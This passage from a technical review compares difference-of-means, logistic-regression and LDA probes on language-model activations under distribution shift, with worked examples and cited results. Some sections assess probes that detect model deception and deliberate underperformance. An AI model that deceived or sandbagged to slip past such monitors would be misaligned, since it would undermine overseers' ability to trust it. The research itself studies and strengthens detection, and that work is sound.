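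Bajwa and Poesio, who ran the Llama-3.1-8B comparison, connect logistic regression's lead on deception and high stakes to Marks and Tegmark's result for the smallest LLaMA-2 model. Model size cannot fully explain that lead, because the medical models also had at most 8 billion parameters, and mass-mean matched or beat logistic regression on them after the wording changed.

### A new dataset can matter more than a new topic

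Results for logistic regression on medical questions suggest that many shifts involve an important change besides topic and wording. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* trained the probe on seven medical specialties and tested it on eight others, and AUROC fell by only 0.031. When the MedQA probe was tested on two other collections of medical exam questions, AUROC fell by 0.12 on MMLU-medical and by 0.21 on MedMCQA, which comes from Indian entrance exams.

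A linear probe trained on MedMCQA reached about 0.77, so linear probes can read that dataset's questions. Rewriting 100 of the questions as MedQA-style case descriptions, with the answers unchanged, left the transferred probe's AUROC at 0.56, so the layout did not cause the drop. The researchers also ruled out specialty and style, because the sum of their measured effects was smaller than the drop. They suspect the cause is how the exam writers constructed the wrong answers, but they did not test this directly.

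Reward data could have the same problem. If the bad responses in the source came from a weak model and those in the target came from people trying to mislead, the shift could be large even with identical requests and a similar style. In the medical comparison, both probes were tested on new wording, which caused a moderate loss, but only logistic regression was tested on a new dataset, which caused a much larger one. There is also no mass-mean result for a change of specialty.

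### Mass-mean across grammar rules and languages

The broadest recent test of mass-mean transfer is *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, in which Li and Kim (2026) built mass-mean probes to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones in 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They counted a probe as successful if its accuracy was significantly higher than that of probes built with shuffled labels, and by at least five percentage points.

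One study first built probes on sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested them on 67 datasets, each targeting a particular kind of error. The probe's success rate ranged from 13% of datasets in the smallest model to 94% in Qwen3-14B. The study then built probes on single datasets and tested them on others. Accuracy was 6.6 points higher on average when the source and target concerned the same area of grammar. But leaving out these same-area pairs lowered the success rate by only 2.2 points, so most of the successful transfer was between different areas.

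Transfer between languages depended more on the model. Li and Kim built probes on English sentences in five of the strongest models and tested them on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin Chinese. The success rate was only slightly lower than with probes built on the target language in the two Llama models, but much lower in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B. A mass-mean direction can therefore still work after a complete change of vocabulary, but only if the model represents the property similarly in both languages.

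Li and Kim tested how much a nuisance feature correlated with the label harms a mass-mean probe. Grammatical sentences are usually more probable, so a probe might detect probability instead of grammar. Li and Kim reversed this correlation in the source data by taking grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth and ungrammatical ones from the most probable fifth. A probe that relied mainly on probability should then have ranked normal target sentences backwards. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. The reversed correlation evidently changed the mean difference too little, or in a direction too poorly aligned with the target's variation, to do much harm.

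The test closest to reward ranking used pairs of sentences that differ only in their grammar. Li and Kim compared how often the probe scored the grammatical sentence higher with how often the model assigned it a higher probability. Depending on the model, the probe did anywhere from 13.4 points worse than the probabilities to 6.9 points better, and the results favoured the probe in larger models. A mass-mean probe can therefore rank pairs better than the model's own probabilities after a shift, though not in every model.

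None of this shows that mass-mean probes transfer better than logistic-regression probes, because Li and Kim did not build a logistic probe. They mention that earlier logistic probes for grammar were generally more accurate, but this difference cannot settle which method is better, because those probes used different data and Li and Kim always read the final layer instead of searching for the best one.

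### Results for both probes

The table covers only comparisons that tested both probes after a shift. The margins are differences in AUROC.

| Study | Shift | Models | Winner after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark, later version | Wording, or topic and wording | LLaMA-2-7B | Logistic regression |
| Marks and Tegmark, later version | Wording, or topic and wording | LLaMA-2-13B and 70B | About equal |
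| Bao and colleagues | Wording (negation) | Llama-2-13B-Chat and stronger | About equal |
| *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* | Wording | Four models, 2B to 8B | About equal with the question token; mass-mean by 0.06 with the answer token |
| *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, sycophancy | Topic | Llama-3.1-8B | Mass-mean by 0.03 with the last token; logistic regression by 0.02 with all tokens |
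| The same study, high stakes | Topic and wording | Llama-3.1-8B | Equal with the last token; logistic regression by 0.04 with all tokens |
| The same study, deception | Topic and wording | Llama-3.1-8B | Mass-mean by 0.13 with the last token; logistic regression by 0.04 with all tokens |
| Apollo Research, deception | Topic and wording | Llama-3.3-70B | Logistic regression against unrelated transcripts; similar against honest responses |

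## Does correcting for covariance help or hurt after a shift?

Covariance correction helps after a shift if the target's hidden states spread around their class averages in the same way as the source's, and it can hurt if they don't. In the earlier two-dimensional example, correction raises source accuracy from 78% to 95%. But if the nuisance feature changes direction, the corrected probe drops to 66% while mass-mean stays at 78%. In the few language-model tests that compare the two after a shift, plain mass-mean mostly does better. The corrected probe may do worse in some of these tests because the covariance was poorly estimated, which is a separate problem and easier to fix.

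### Whitening, then projecting

The corrected probe, LDA, gives a hidden state h the score

(μ₊ − μ₋)ᵀS⁻¹h,

where S is the within-class covariance matrix. Marks and Tegmark point out that this is a mass-mean probe in different coordinates. Multiply every hidden state by W = S^(−1/2), an operation called whitening. Within each class, the whitened states have the same variance in every direction. Then project them onto the whitened mean difference. The result equals the formula above because W times W is S⁻¹.

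In the two-dimensional example, the variance is 4.25 along the nuisance direction, (0.6, 0.8), and 0.25 along the perpendicular direction, (0.8, −0.6). Whitening divides each component by its standard deviation, which is 2.06 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The mean difference, (2, 0), has components of 1.2 and 1.6 along these directions, and whitening changes them to 0.58 and 3.2. The whitened difference therefore lies mostly along the perpendicular direction, which is free of the nuisance. In the original coordinates, the probe's direction is (1, −0.68), the same as for unpenalised logistic regression (Theorem F.1).

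Marks and Tegmark apply the covariance correction only when classifying source data, because the correction requires the covariance of the data being classified, and the source covariance may be wrong for another dataset. Their transfer results therefore don't show how well the corrected probe would have transferred.

### A nuisance feature that changes

Suppose the target has the same class averages and noise as the source, and only the nuisance feature differs. The table gives the accuracy of the two probes built on the source.

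| Nuisance in the target | Mass-mean, (1, 0) | Corrected, (1, −0.68) |
|---|---|---|
| Along (0.6, 0.8), as in the source | 78% | 95% |
| Absent | 98% | 95% |
| Along (0.6, −0.8) | 78% | 66% |

The corrected probe uses the second number to estimate the nuisance in the first, then subtracts that estimate. This works in the source because the nuisance raises both numbers. When the nuisance is absent, the subtraction only adds noise. When the nuisance raises one number and lowers the other, the subtraction adds to the error. The nuisance then contributes 5.26 to the variance of the corrected scores, compared with 1.44 for mass-mean.

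Correction can help even when the target's covariance differs from the source's. If the nuisance variance stays at 4, correction helps when the target's nuisance direction is between about 1 and 70 degrees from the mean difference, measured towards the source's nuisance direction, which is at 53 degrees. It hurts at any other angle. The possible angles span 180 degrees, so correction would hurt more often than it helped if all angles were equally likely.

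When a probe is used to rank responses, the relevant covariance is that of the differences between paired responses. Correcting for it therefore risks hurting the probe after a shift only if features such as length or tone vary differently within the target pairs than within the training pairs.

Correction also creates a risk in directions where the source hardly varies, because dividing by a small variance produces a large weight. Suppose the hidden states have ten more numbers that carry no information about quality, each with a variance of 0.01 in the source. With 50 good and 50 bad examples, chance would typically leave a difference of about 0.02 between the good and bad means of each number. Mass-mean gives each number a weight of 0.02, but correction divides by 0.01 and gives it a weight of 2. These larger weights hardly affect accuracy on the source. But if each number's variance rises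 to 1 in the target, the corrected probe's accuracy falls from about 95% to 77%, even if the original nuisance hasn't changed. Mass-mean's accuracy stays at 78%.

### Estimating thousands of variances from hundreds of examples

These calculations assume that the source covariance is known exactly. In practice it has to be estimated, and the covariance matrix of a hidden state with 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million distinct entries. With 500 examples, the estimated within-class matrix has rank at most 498, so the estimated variance is zero in thousands of directions and the matrix has no inverse.

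The covariance matrix becomes invertible before there is enough data to estimate its inverse reliably. If the true variance is 1 in every direction and there are twice as many examples as dimensions, the estimated variances range from about 0.09 to 2.9. Inverting the matrix then gives some directions about 34 times as much weight as others purely by chance.

*HalluTracer* (2026) shows this kind of overfitting on a smaller scale. It combines probe outputs from several layers, using either a plain average or weights based on their inverse covariance. As the number of covariance entries rose relative to the number of training examples, the advantage of the covariance weights did not grow in any of 18 conditions. Their signal-to-noise ratio improved on the training data but worsened on held-out data.

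The usual remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance with a simpler matrix:

S_α = (1 − α)S + ατI.

Here τ is the average variance per dimension, I is the identity matrix, and α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0 the probe is ordinary LDA, and with α = 1 it is mass-mean. Intermediate values of α give the same directions as penalised logistic regression on Gaussian classes. Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage, a common version, estimates α from the data.

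Shrinkage also limits the damage from a changed nuisance. The table shows its effect in the two-dimensional example, where S is known exactly.

| Shrinkage α | Source | Nuisance absent | Nuisance along (0.6, −0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (LDA) | 95% | 95% | 66% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 95% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 89% | 97% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 80% | 98% | 76% |
| 1 (mass-mean) | 78% | 98% | 78% |

The best α for the source is therefore not the best for every target, and Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage uses no information about the target. It corrects for having too few examples, not for a change in the covariance.

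Some methods shrink towards a different matrix. *Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention* (2025) keeps the estimated variance of each activation entry and shrinks only the covariances between entries. Full shrinkage then gives the mean difference with each entry divided by the variance of the corresponding activation entry, which is not the mass-mean direction unless the variances are equal.

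Results can depend heavily on whether and how researchers regularise the covariance. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) compared four approaches in a detector of harmful intent. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

| Covariance estimate | Llama-8B | With 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Variances only | 85.2 | 78.3 |
| Small fixed multiple of I added | 86.0 | 81.7 |
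| Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage | 86.3 | 79.6 |

Each of the three forms of regularisation made the detector far better, and the differences between them were small. With 100 examples, adding a fixed multiple of the identity matrix scored higher than Ledoit-Wolf, although the paper says Ledoit-Wolf has a particular advantage when data is scarce.

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) compared how well several linear probes tell factual answers from hallucinated ones, using three datasets and three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The comparison did not include a distribution shift.

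| Probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.834 |
| LDA with Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression, no penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression, L2 penalty | 0.952 |
| Whitening, then logistic regression with an L2 penalty | 0.790 |

Shrinkage LDA closed 73% of the gap between the mean difference and the best logistic probe, so the covariance contained a lot of useful information about the source. But whitening the states before fitting the same logistic probe made it worse than the mean difference. Lee and colleagues attribute this to whitening amplifying noise in directions with little variance. The L2 penalty normally suppresses these directions because using them requires large weights, and whitening removes that protection. An LDA result without details of the shrinkage is therefore weak evidence about covariance correction in general.

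### Tests after a shift

Mallen and colleagues tested probes on the quirky models under a combined shift, from Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones. LDA had a PGR of 0.60, compared with 0.69 for mass-mean and 0.68 for logistic regression. Given the average gap between floor and ceiling, that puts LDA only about 0.03 AUROC below mass-mean. The table shows how the comparison changed with the setup.

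| Setup | LDA | Mass-mean |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, LoRA fine-tuning | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Mistral 7B, single prompt template | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Mistral 7B, mixture of templates | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Mistral 7B, standardised templates | 0.48 | 0.78 |

Mass-mean led in every row, though three of the leads were 0.04 or less. In the main experiment, the results varied between datasets. Mass-mean led on six, LDA led on two, and they tied on one, excluding capital cities and book authors, whose PGRs are too noisy to use. The largest gap was on subtraction problems, where mass-mean scored 0.68 and LDA 0.35. LDA led by 0.78 to 0.65 on judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another.

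Mallen and colleagues trained each probe on at most 4,000 examples, while the hidden states of Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B have 4,096 dimensions. Estimation error could therefore explain part of LDA's deficit. The gap between LDA and logistic regression also suggests estimation error. The two would find the same direction with unlimited Gaussian data, so a changed covariance alone should have hurt both.

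The search over about 1,400 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat helps separate the two causes. LDA transferred poorly between its 18 datasets, even though it apparently did better than mass-mean on held-out source data. The write-up's wording of this comparison is ambiguous, but Samuel Marks read it that way and said that in his own experiments, too, LDA improved results on the source but generalised worse than a plain difference of means.

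Estimation error alone doesn't easily explain this pattern, since a covariance estimate bad enough to cause it should also have hurt LDA on the source. A change in covariance between datasets is a more natural explanation, though the two problems can combine. The search used only 400 training questions per probe for 5,120-dimensional hidden states, so LDA could easily have put large weights on directions that barely varied in the source but varied much more in other datasets.

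*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tested all three probes on transfer between its five types of truth in Llama-3.3-70B, and selected logistic regression over mass-mean and LDA. The comparison was somewhat biased towards logistic regression, because the researchers had used it to choose the five layers on which they compared the probes. Still, the result suggests that a probe can benefit from the source's covariance after a shift if the penalty is suitable. The researchers chose the penalty by testing six values on transfer between those same five types, which a developer without target labels couldn't do.

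The same paper provides evidence that the target's covariance determines which probes transfer. For each pair of datasets, it compared the source and target probes using cosine similarity weighted by the covariance of the test data, which is in effect the correlation between the probes' scores. The weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, while ordinary cosine similarity explained 56%. It is less useful for choosing a probe in advance, because computing it requires labels from both datasets.

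### When correction protects against a shift

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, reach a more favourable conclusion. They study features that predict the label in the source data but not reliably elsewhere. They show that maximum-margin classifiers favour directions in which the data vary most, and so tend to rely on such a feature if it has a large variance. Whitening removes this preference, and it improved robustness on synthetic data and standard benchmarks.

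Correcting a mean difference can help for a similar reason. In the earlier example of Alice and Bob, the correction stopped the probe from ranking Bob's answers backwards, but only when the model's intended answer varied widely within each class.

Whether correcting for covariance helps depends partly on whether the nuisance is correlated with the label. If they are correlated, the mean difference already contains the nuisance, and correction reduces its weight when it is noisy. Otherwise, the mean difference leaves the nuisance out, and correction gives it a weight that may be wrong for the target distribution.

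### Using a covariance from somewhere else

Developers often have plenty of target responses but no labels for them. They can still estimate the target's covariance, and use it to correct a mean difference from the source. Unlabelled data gives the total covariance, which includes the difference between the classes as well as the spread within them. If the class averages are at m and −m and the classes are balanced, the total covariance is

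S + mmᵀ.

Multiplying m by the inverse of this matrix gives the same direction as multiplying it by S⁻¹, so the extra term does no harm. In the two-dimensional example with the nuisance along (0.6, −0.8), this correction gives the direction (1, 0.68) and restores accuracy to 95%.

The method relies on the mean difference being the same in both datasets. If good and bad responses differ along another direction in the target dataset, that difference counts as unwanted spread, and the correction reduces the weight on what the probe should detect.

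Sun, Feng and Saenko (2016), in *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, developed a related method for images. Their version of LDA whitens the mean difference with the source covariance and the test examples with the target covariance, giving the direction

S_T^(−1/2) S_S^(−1/2)(μ₊ − μ₋),

where S_S and S_T are the source and target covariances. Whitening target examples with the source covariance, they argue, can leave them correlated. In the two-dimensional example, their formula gives 84% with both within-class covariances known, which is better than mass-mean but worse than using the target covariance throughout. Their formula keeps the whitened mean difference fixed, whereas in the example the unwhitened one stays the same.

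They also used the target covariance to transform source examples before training a linear classifier. On 12 shifts between collections of object photographs, this raised average accuracy from 37.8% to 46.7%. These results come from 800-dimensional image features, and language-model hidden states could behave differently.

Another option is to pool the covariance from several sources. Suppose half the source data has its nuisance along (0.6, 0.8) and half along (0.6, −0.8). The two numbers are uncorrelated in the pooled covariance, so the corrected probe is the same as mass-mean and scores 78% on both kinds of data. Pooling keeps corrections that suit all the sources and weakens those that differ between them.

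Statistics estimated from a large pool of data can still work poorly if the data don't resemble the target. Sun, Feng and Saenko tested object detectors on webcam images using covariances and background averages from different collections. With training examples from a digital camera, average precision was 66.5 using statistics from that camera's images and 37.7 using statistics from 10,000 general photographs. The general photographs also gave the worst results with two other sources of training examples.

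### Keeping a few principal components

A probe can also ignore most directions. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by training logistic-regression probes on role-playing scenarios and evaluating them on other kinds of deception. They found the top 100 principal components of the source states (the perpendicular directions along which the states vary most), then looked for a smaller set that would transfer.

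To see how well a probe could transfer, Yoo and Skapars added components one at a time, always choosing the one that most improved AUROC on labelled target examples. They fitted the probe's weights only on source data. The search stopped after 8 to 15 components on average, depending on the target. They also tried a more practical method that used no target data. They gave a language model the source examples with the highest and lowest values on each component, and had it describe the contrast and rate how well it should generalise. They kept the 19 components that received the top score in two separate runs.

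| Probe | Report on insider trading | Deliberate underperformance |
|---|---|---|
| All dimensions | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen by the language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

On a third target, where a model confirms or denies insider trading, the ordinary probe already had an AUROC of 0.874, which left little room for improvement.

Part of the benefit could come from easier estimation, because the covariance of 19 components has only 190 distinct entries. But that can't be the main reason, since keeping the 19 components with the largest variance did much worse on both targets in the table. Choosing the components that the source probe weighted most heavily was no better than using all dimensions.

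The two-dimensional example shows why source data alone may not identify which components to keep for the target. A probe that keeps only the direction with less within-class variance, (0.8, −0.6), is 94% accurate on the source, while one that keeps only (0.6, 0.8) is 61% accurate. If the target's nuisance lies along (0.6, −0.8), the first probe's accuracy falls to 66% and the second's rises to 79%.

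The figures for components chosen with target labels are an upper bound on what selection could achieve, not an estimate of performance on an unlabelled target. Selection by the language model is a fairer test, and it closed 78% of the gap to that bound on insider trading but only 25% on deliberate underperformance. Yoo and Skapars used one model and one source dataset, and they didn't try mass-mean on the selected components. Mass-mean might gain less from selection than logistic regression did, because it already gives little weight to directions in which the class averages barely differ.

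## Why might a difference of means be more robust?

Nobody has proved that a mean difference should transfer better than logistic regression, but researchers have suggested three reasons why it sometimes does. The first is a set of theorems showing that the mean difference is the safest direction for editing hidden states, though they do not cover using a probe on new data. The second is that the model may use the mean-difference direction. Edits suggest that it does, but several experiments cast doubt on whether directions the model uses transfer better. The third is that an average depends less on the particular examples in the source data. This is well supported, but nobody has shown that it causes better transfer.

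### What a probe needs in order to transfer

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, use a standard formula for the AUROC of any direction w on target data. If the scores are Gaussian within each class, then

AUROC = Φ(SNR/√2), where SNR = w·δ_T / √(wᵀS_T w).

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, δ_T is the mean difference in the target, and S_T is the target's within-class covariance. The signal-to-noise ratio, SNR, compares the gap between the two classes' mean probe scores with the spread of scores within each class. The formula closely matched the measured AUROCs of logistic probes in Llama-3.3-70B.

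In the earlier two-dimensional example, mass-mean has an SNR of 1.54 and an AUROC of 0.86 on the source, while logistic regression has 3.25 and 0.99. If the nuisance moves to (0.6, −0.8), logistic regression's SNR falls to 0.84 and its AUROC to 0.72, while mass-mean's stay the same. To explain mass-mean's robustness, we therefore have to show why its direction would have a higher SNR than logistic regression's on data it was not fitted to.

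### Belrose's theorems

Nora Belrose of EleutherAI, an AI research group, published the theorems in *Diff-in-means concept editing is worst-case optimal* (2023). Belrose calls a linear predictor admissible if its average loss is lower than that of the best constant predictor, which gives every example the same score. Write δ for the mean difference μ₊ − μ₋. The first theorem states that the weights β of every admissible predictor satisfy β·δ > 0. It holds for any convex loss that never rises when a score moves in the right direction, including the logistic loss. The proof is short:

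1. Suppose β·δ ≤ 0. The average score of the good examples is then no higher than that of the bad ones.
2. Replace each score with the average for its class. Because the loss is convex, this cannot raise the average loss.
3. Replace both class averages with the overall average. Good examples' scores stay the same or rise, and bad examples' scores stay the same or fall, so again the loss cannot rise.
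4. Every example now has the same score. The original predictor was therefore no better than a constant, so it was not admissible.

The second theorem is the converse. Any direction with a positive dot product with δ becomes admissible after suitable rescaling and a suitable intercept.

The third theorem concerns editing a hidden state. Adding a vector u to the state changes a predictor's output by u·β. Suppose the later layers read a concept using some unknown admissible β. This β has a positive component along δ, but its component perpendicular to δ could be anything. If u also has a component perpendicular to δ, then for some admissible β the edit will change the output in the wrong direction, by an arbitrarily large amount. Only an edit along δ changes the output in the right direction for every admissible β.

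In the two-dimensional example, suppose the later layers read quality along (1, 2). Adding the mass-mean direction, (1, 0), raises their output by 1. Adding the logistic direction, (1, −0.68), lowers it by 0.36, even though the logistic probe is the better classifier. The guarantee covers only the sign of the change, not its size, which could be tiny.

Two related results also concern editing. A follow-up post from EleutherAI covers removing all linear information about a two-class concept when the labels are known. With balanced classes, the smallest change that does this moves every example half of δ towards the other class. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) proves that, if one fixed vector is added to every bad state, the average paired difference is the vector that brings the bad states closest to their good partners in squared distance.

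Mallen and colleagues suggest that Belrose's theorems may help explain why mass-mean transferred well in their experiments. Belrose is more cautious and leaves a theoretical explanation of robust read-out to future work.

The editing argument carries over to reading if we assume that the target's mean difference, δ_T, has a positive dot product with the source's. Applied to the target, the first two theorems imply that a source direction w can beat a constant there only if w·δ_T > 0. If the assumption is all we know about δ_T, the source's mean difference is the only direction certain to satisfy this condition. But we usually cannot check the assumption without target labels, and it is false in the earlier example of Alice and Bob, where the mean differences are (2, 4) and (2, −4) and their dot product is −12. Even when w satisfies the condition, for Gaussian scores this means only that its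 AUROC is above 0.5.

### Does the model use the mean-difference direction?

Mallen and colleagues also offer a causal argument. Earlier work on causality gives some reason to think that predictors based on a variable's causes are more robust to distribution shifts than predictors based only on its correlates. If the model computes its answers from a certain direction, its later layers apply the same weights to that direction in every context, so the direction might keep its meaning. A logistic probe could instead rely on cues that the model doesn't use.

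Marks and Tegmark tested which directions affect a model's answers. They showed LLaMA-2 models two Spanish translations labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a third translation to label. At the end of the third statement, they added a probe's direction to the hidden states if the statement was false and subtracted it if the statement was true. An effect of 0 means the edit did nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model labelled false statements as true with as much confidence as it normally labels true ones, or the reverse.

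None of the directions in the table came from translations. In each cell, the first number is the effect of making false statements seem true, and the second is the effect of making true ones seem false.

| Source of the direction | Logistic, 13B | Mass-mean, 13B | Logistic, 70B | Mass-mean, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13, 0.19 | 0.77, 0.90 | 0.55, 0.99 | 0.58, 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33, 0.52 | 0.85, 0.97 | 0.61, 1.00 | 0.81, 0.95 |
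| "Larger than" | 0.28, 0.27 | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.61, 0.96 | 0.67, 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07, 0.13 | 0.26, 0.53 | 0.54, 1.02 | 0.66, 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05, 0.08 | 0.70, 0.54 | 0.18, 0.46 | 0.68, 0.27 |

In the 13-billion-parameter model, the mass-mean direction had a much larger effect for every source. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the gap was small. Across the four sources of true and false statements, the mass-mean direction averaged 0.68 and 0.97, compared with 0.58 and 0.99 for logistic regression.

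Some of the gap in the smaller model may come from the size of the edits. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it to the average false statement would give that statement the same probe score as the average true one. For mass-mean, that edit is the whole mean difference. For any other probe, the edit's length is the length of the mean difference multiplied by the cosine between the probe's direction and the mean difference.

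In the two-dimensional example, the cosine is 0.83, so the logistic edit is 17% shorter than the mass-mean edit. The difference can be far larger in real networks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fitted 150 linear probes in two models and compared their weights with a direction almost identical to the mean difference. The median cosine was 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other. At 0.30, the probe's edit would be 70% shorter than the mass-mean edit.

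Mallen and colleagues used a different edit on their quirky models. They reflected each hidden state h in the plane perpendicular to the probe's direction:

h′ = h − 2((h − μ)·w)w,

where μ is the average hidden state and w has length 1. A state that was above average along w becomes equally far below average, and nothing else changes. Reflecting along the mass-mean direction affected the model's answers much more than reflecting along the logistic or LDA direction.

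The edits differ in size here too. A reflection moves each state by twice its distance from the average along w, and logistic regression tends to find directions with little spread. In the two-dimensional example, the mass-mean reflection typically moves states 1.7 times as far as the logistic one. Giving all edits the same length would remove this problem from both experiments.

The reflections had relatively little effect in the middle layers, where mass-mean transferred best. Mallen and colleagues suggest that the model may be fragile, so an edit's disturbance grows over the remaining layers and hides the direction's real influence. They also measured the effects against Bob's labels in Bob's contexts, and many of those labels are wrong. A direction that completely controlled Bob's answers would be a poor guide to the truth, so a large effect is not evidence that a direction tracks the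 truth.

### Do directions that the model uses transfer better?

Marks and Tegmark's own results do not support this step of the argument. In LLaMA-2-13B, mass-mean affected the model's answers far more than logistic regression did, but the two classified statements from new datasets about equally well.

The direction from likely and unlikely text is a clearer counterexample. The text contains no factual claims, and each passage ends with either the model's most likely next token or its 100th most likely. The mass-mean direction from this data had an effect of 0.70 on false translations in the 13-billion-parameter model, almost as large as the 0.77 for the direction from the cities data. Yet probes trained on the likely and unlikely text classified truth badly and did worse than chance on some datasets.

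Marks and Tegmark suggest that the edit worked because true translations are also much more probable than false ones. Truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 in the translation data, so making a statement seem probable also makes it seem true. For negated translations the correlation is −0.89, so a probe that detects probability ranks false statements above true ones. The model may use this direction, but the direction represents something that matches truth only in some datasets.

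A probe direction that classifies more accurately can have less effect when used to edit the model's activations. Adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" training data made probes more accurate on translations but reduced the mass-mean direction's effect on false translations from 0.71 to 0.26.

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested more directly whether the parts of a model that drive its answers also stay the same across formats. They gave four models examples of seven relations, such as antonyms, as open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions. They then ranked the attention heads by how much copying a head's activations into a scrambled prompt restored the right answer, and separately by how similarly the head represented the same relation in different formats. No model had more than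 four heads in the top 20 of both rankings.

They also added up the average activations of the top heads on each ranking and used the totals to steer the models. The vector from the causal heads worked better when the format stayed the same. The vector from the format-independent heads had smaller effects but held up better when the format changed. In one example, the vectors came from multiple-choice questions and the model had to give the opposite of "salty". The causal vector raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 percentage points, while the format-independent one raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 points. Both vectors are built from averages, so the result does not compare mass-mean with logistic regression, but it does contradict the assumption that whatever drives the output will also be the most stable.

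*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* also found that the direction that transferred best as a probe was not the most useful for steering. A direction trained on all the paper's types of truth and lying classified every type with at least 85% accuracy. But steering an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with such a direction on 1,024 factual questions reduced its preference for correct answers by 0.07 in log-probability, while directions specific to one type raised it by 0.05 on average. Both effects are small. The paper attributes the difference to the general direction mixing factual truth with sycophancy, while the test covers only facts.

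### How much do successful edits show?

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* challenges the use of edits as evidence. It repeats Li and colleagues' steering experiment on Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA-7B. When the edits were mean differences, the 16 attention heads with the most accurate probes worked much better than 16 random heads, which seems to show that those heads store truthfulness. But when the researchers trained the edits to make the answers as truthful as possible, random heads worked as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as fine-tuning the whole model. Of 24 heads they edited one at a time, five were just as effective, and none of those five had an accurate probe.

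The critique is about where a concept is stored rather than which direction represents it. It applies less strongly to mass-mean probes because Marks and Tegmark never trained their directions to change the model's answers, whereas the random heads worked only after training on the desired behaviour. Still, a successful edit shows only that later layers respond to the change, and the model may not normally represent the concept that way.

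Different directions can also work equally well. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) built mean-difference vectors for 36 behaviours using seven types of prompt. For the same behaviour, different prompt types gave vectors that pointed in different directions but steered about equally well. Vectors were more reliable for behaviours whose positive and negative examples were better separated along the mean difference, so reading and steering are somewhat connected. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found the same pattern in classification. Its trained probes and contrastive vectors had quite different directions but sorted a model's medical errors into three types with 51.2% and 51.5% accuracy.

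Mean differences are not always the best edits either. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) tried to make an image generator draw a kuvasz, a breed of dog. A mean-difference direction succeeded 6.2% of the time and a learned direction 30.5%. The paper tested only this class. The result is consistent with the worst-case guarantee, which still allows another direction to work better in a particular network.

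### The bias and variance of a mean

The statistical explanation is that logistic regression has many more ways to fit accidental patterns in the source data. Mass-mean only has to estimate two averages, whereas logistic regression also has to learn, in effect, how thousands of dimensions vary together. This explanation does not depend on what the model uses.

LDA shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose the spread is equal in every direction, so that the mean difference is the best possible direction, and we know both class averages exactly. If we estimate the covariance from n examples in d dimensions, the cosine between the corrected direction and the best one is about √(1 − d/n). The corrected direction is then about 45 degrees off with twice as many examples as dimensions, and still about 18 degrees off with ten times as many. Mass-mean avoids this error because it never estimates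 the covariance.

The drawback is that mass-mean is biased when the spread is unequal. It does not correct for the spread however much data it has, so more examples would not raise its 78% source accuracy in the two-dimensional example. Penalised logistic regression is a compromise between mass-mean and unpenalised logistic regression.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* confirms that the mean difference is more stable than the probe's weights. The researchers trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the data each time, and compared the two versions that agreed least. For the probe's weights, the median cosine was 0.82 in one model and 0.84 in the other. For the mean difference, it was 0.99 in both. Any two versions shared three-quarters of their training examples, so probes trained on entirely separate samples would probably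 agree less. The earlier comparison of English topics split into halves gave a similar result.

However, a stable direction can be consistently wrong, for example if good responses in the source are usually longer.

Sampling error should hurt logistic regression, like LDA, on new examples from the source as well as on the target. It therefore doesn't alone explain why logistic regression often does better than the difference of means on the source but loses that advantage after a shift. The target's covariance may also differ from the source's, and more source data would not fix that.

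If sampling error is the main problem, a stronger penalty should improve transfer. The evidence is mixed. For transfer between types of truth, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* selected a penalty of 10⁻⁴, the second weakest of the six it tried. Fel and colleagues, however, got steadily better results as they moved from the classifier's direction towards the mean difference on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background is correlated with the type of bird. But they used the direction to specify a concept, not to rank examples.

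*Causal Regularization* (2019) connects the statistical explanation with the causal one. It suggests that when the aim is a causal model, the penalty should be stronger than prediction on the source domain requires, partly because many researchers expect causal models to generalise better across domains. The paper calls its assumptions oversimplified, and it does not study language models.

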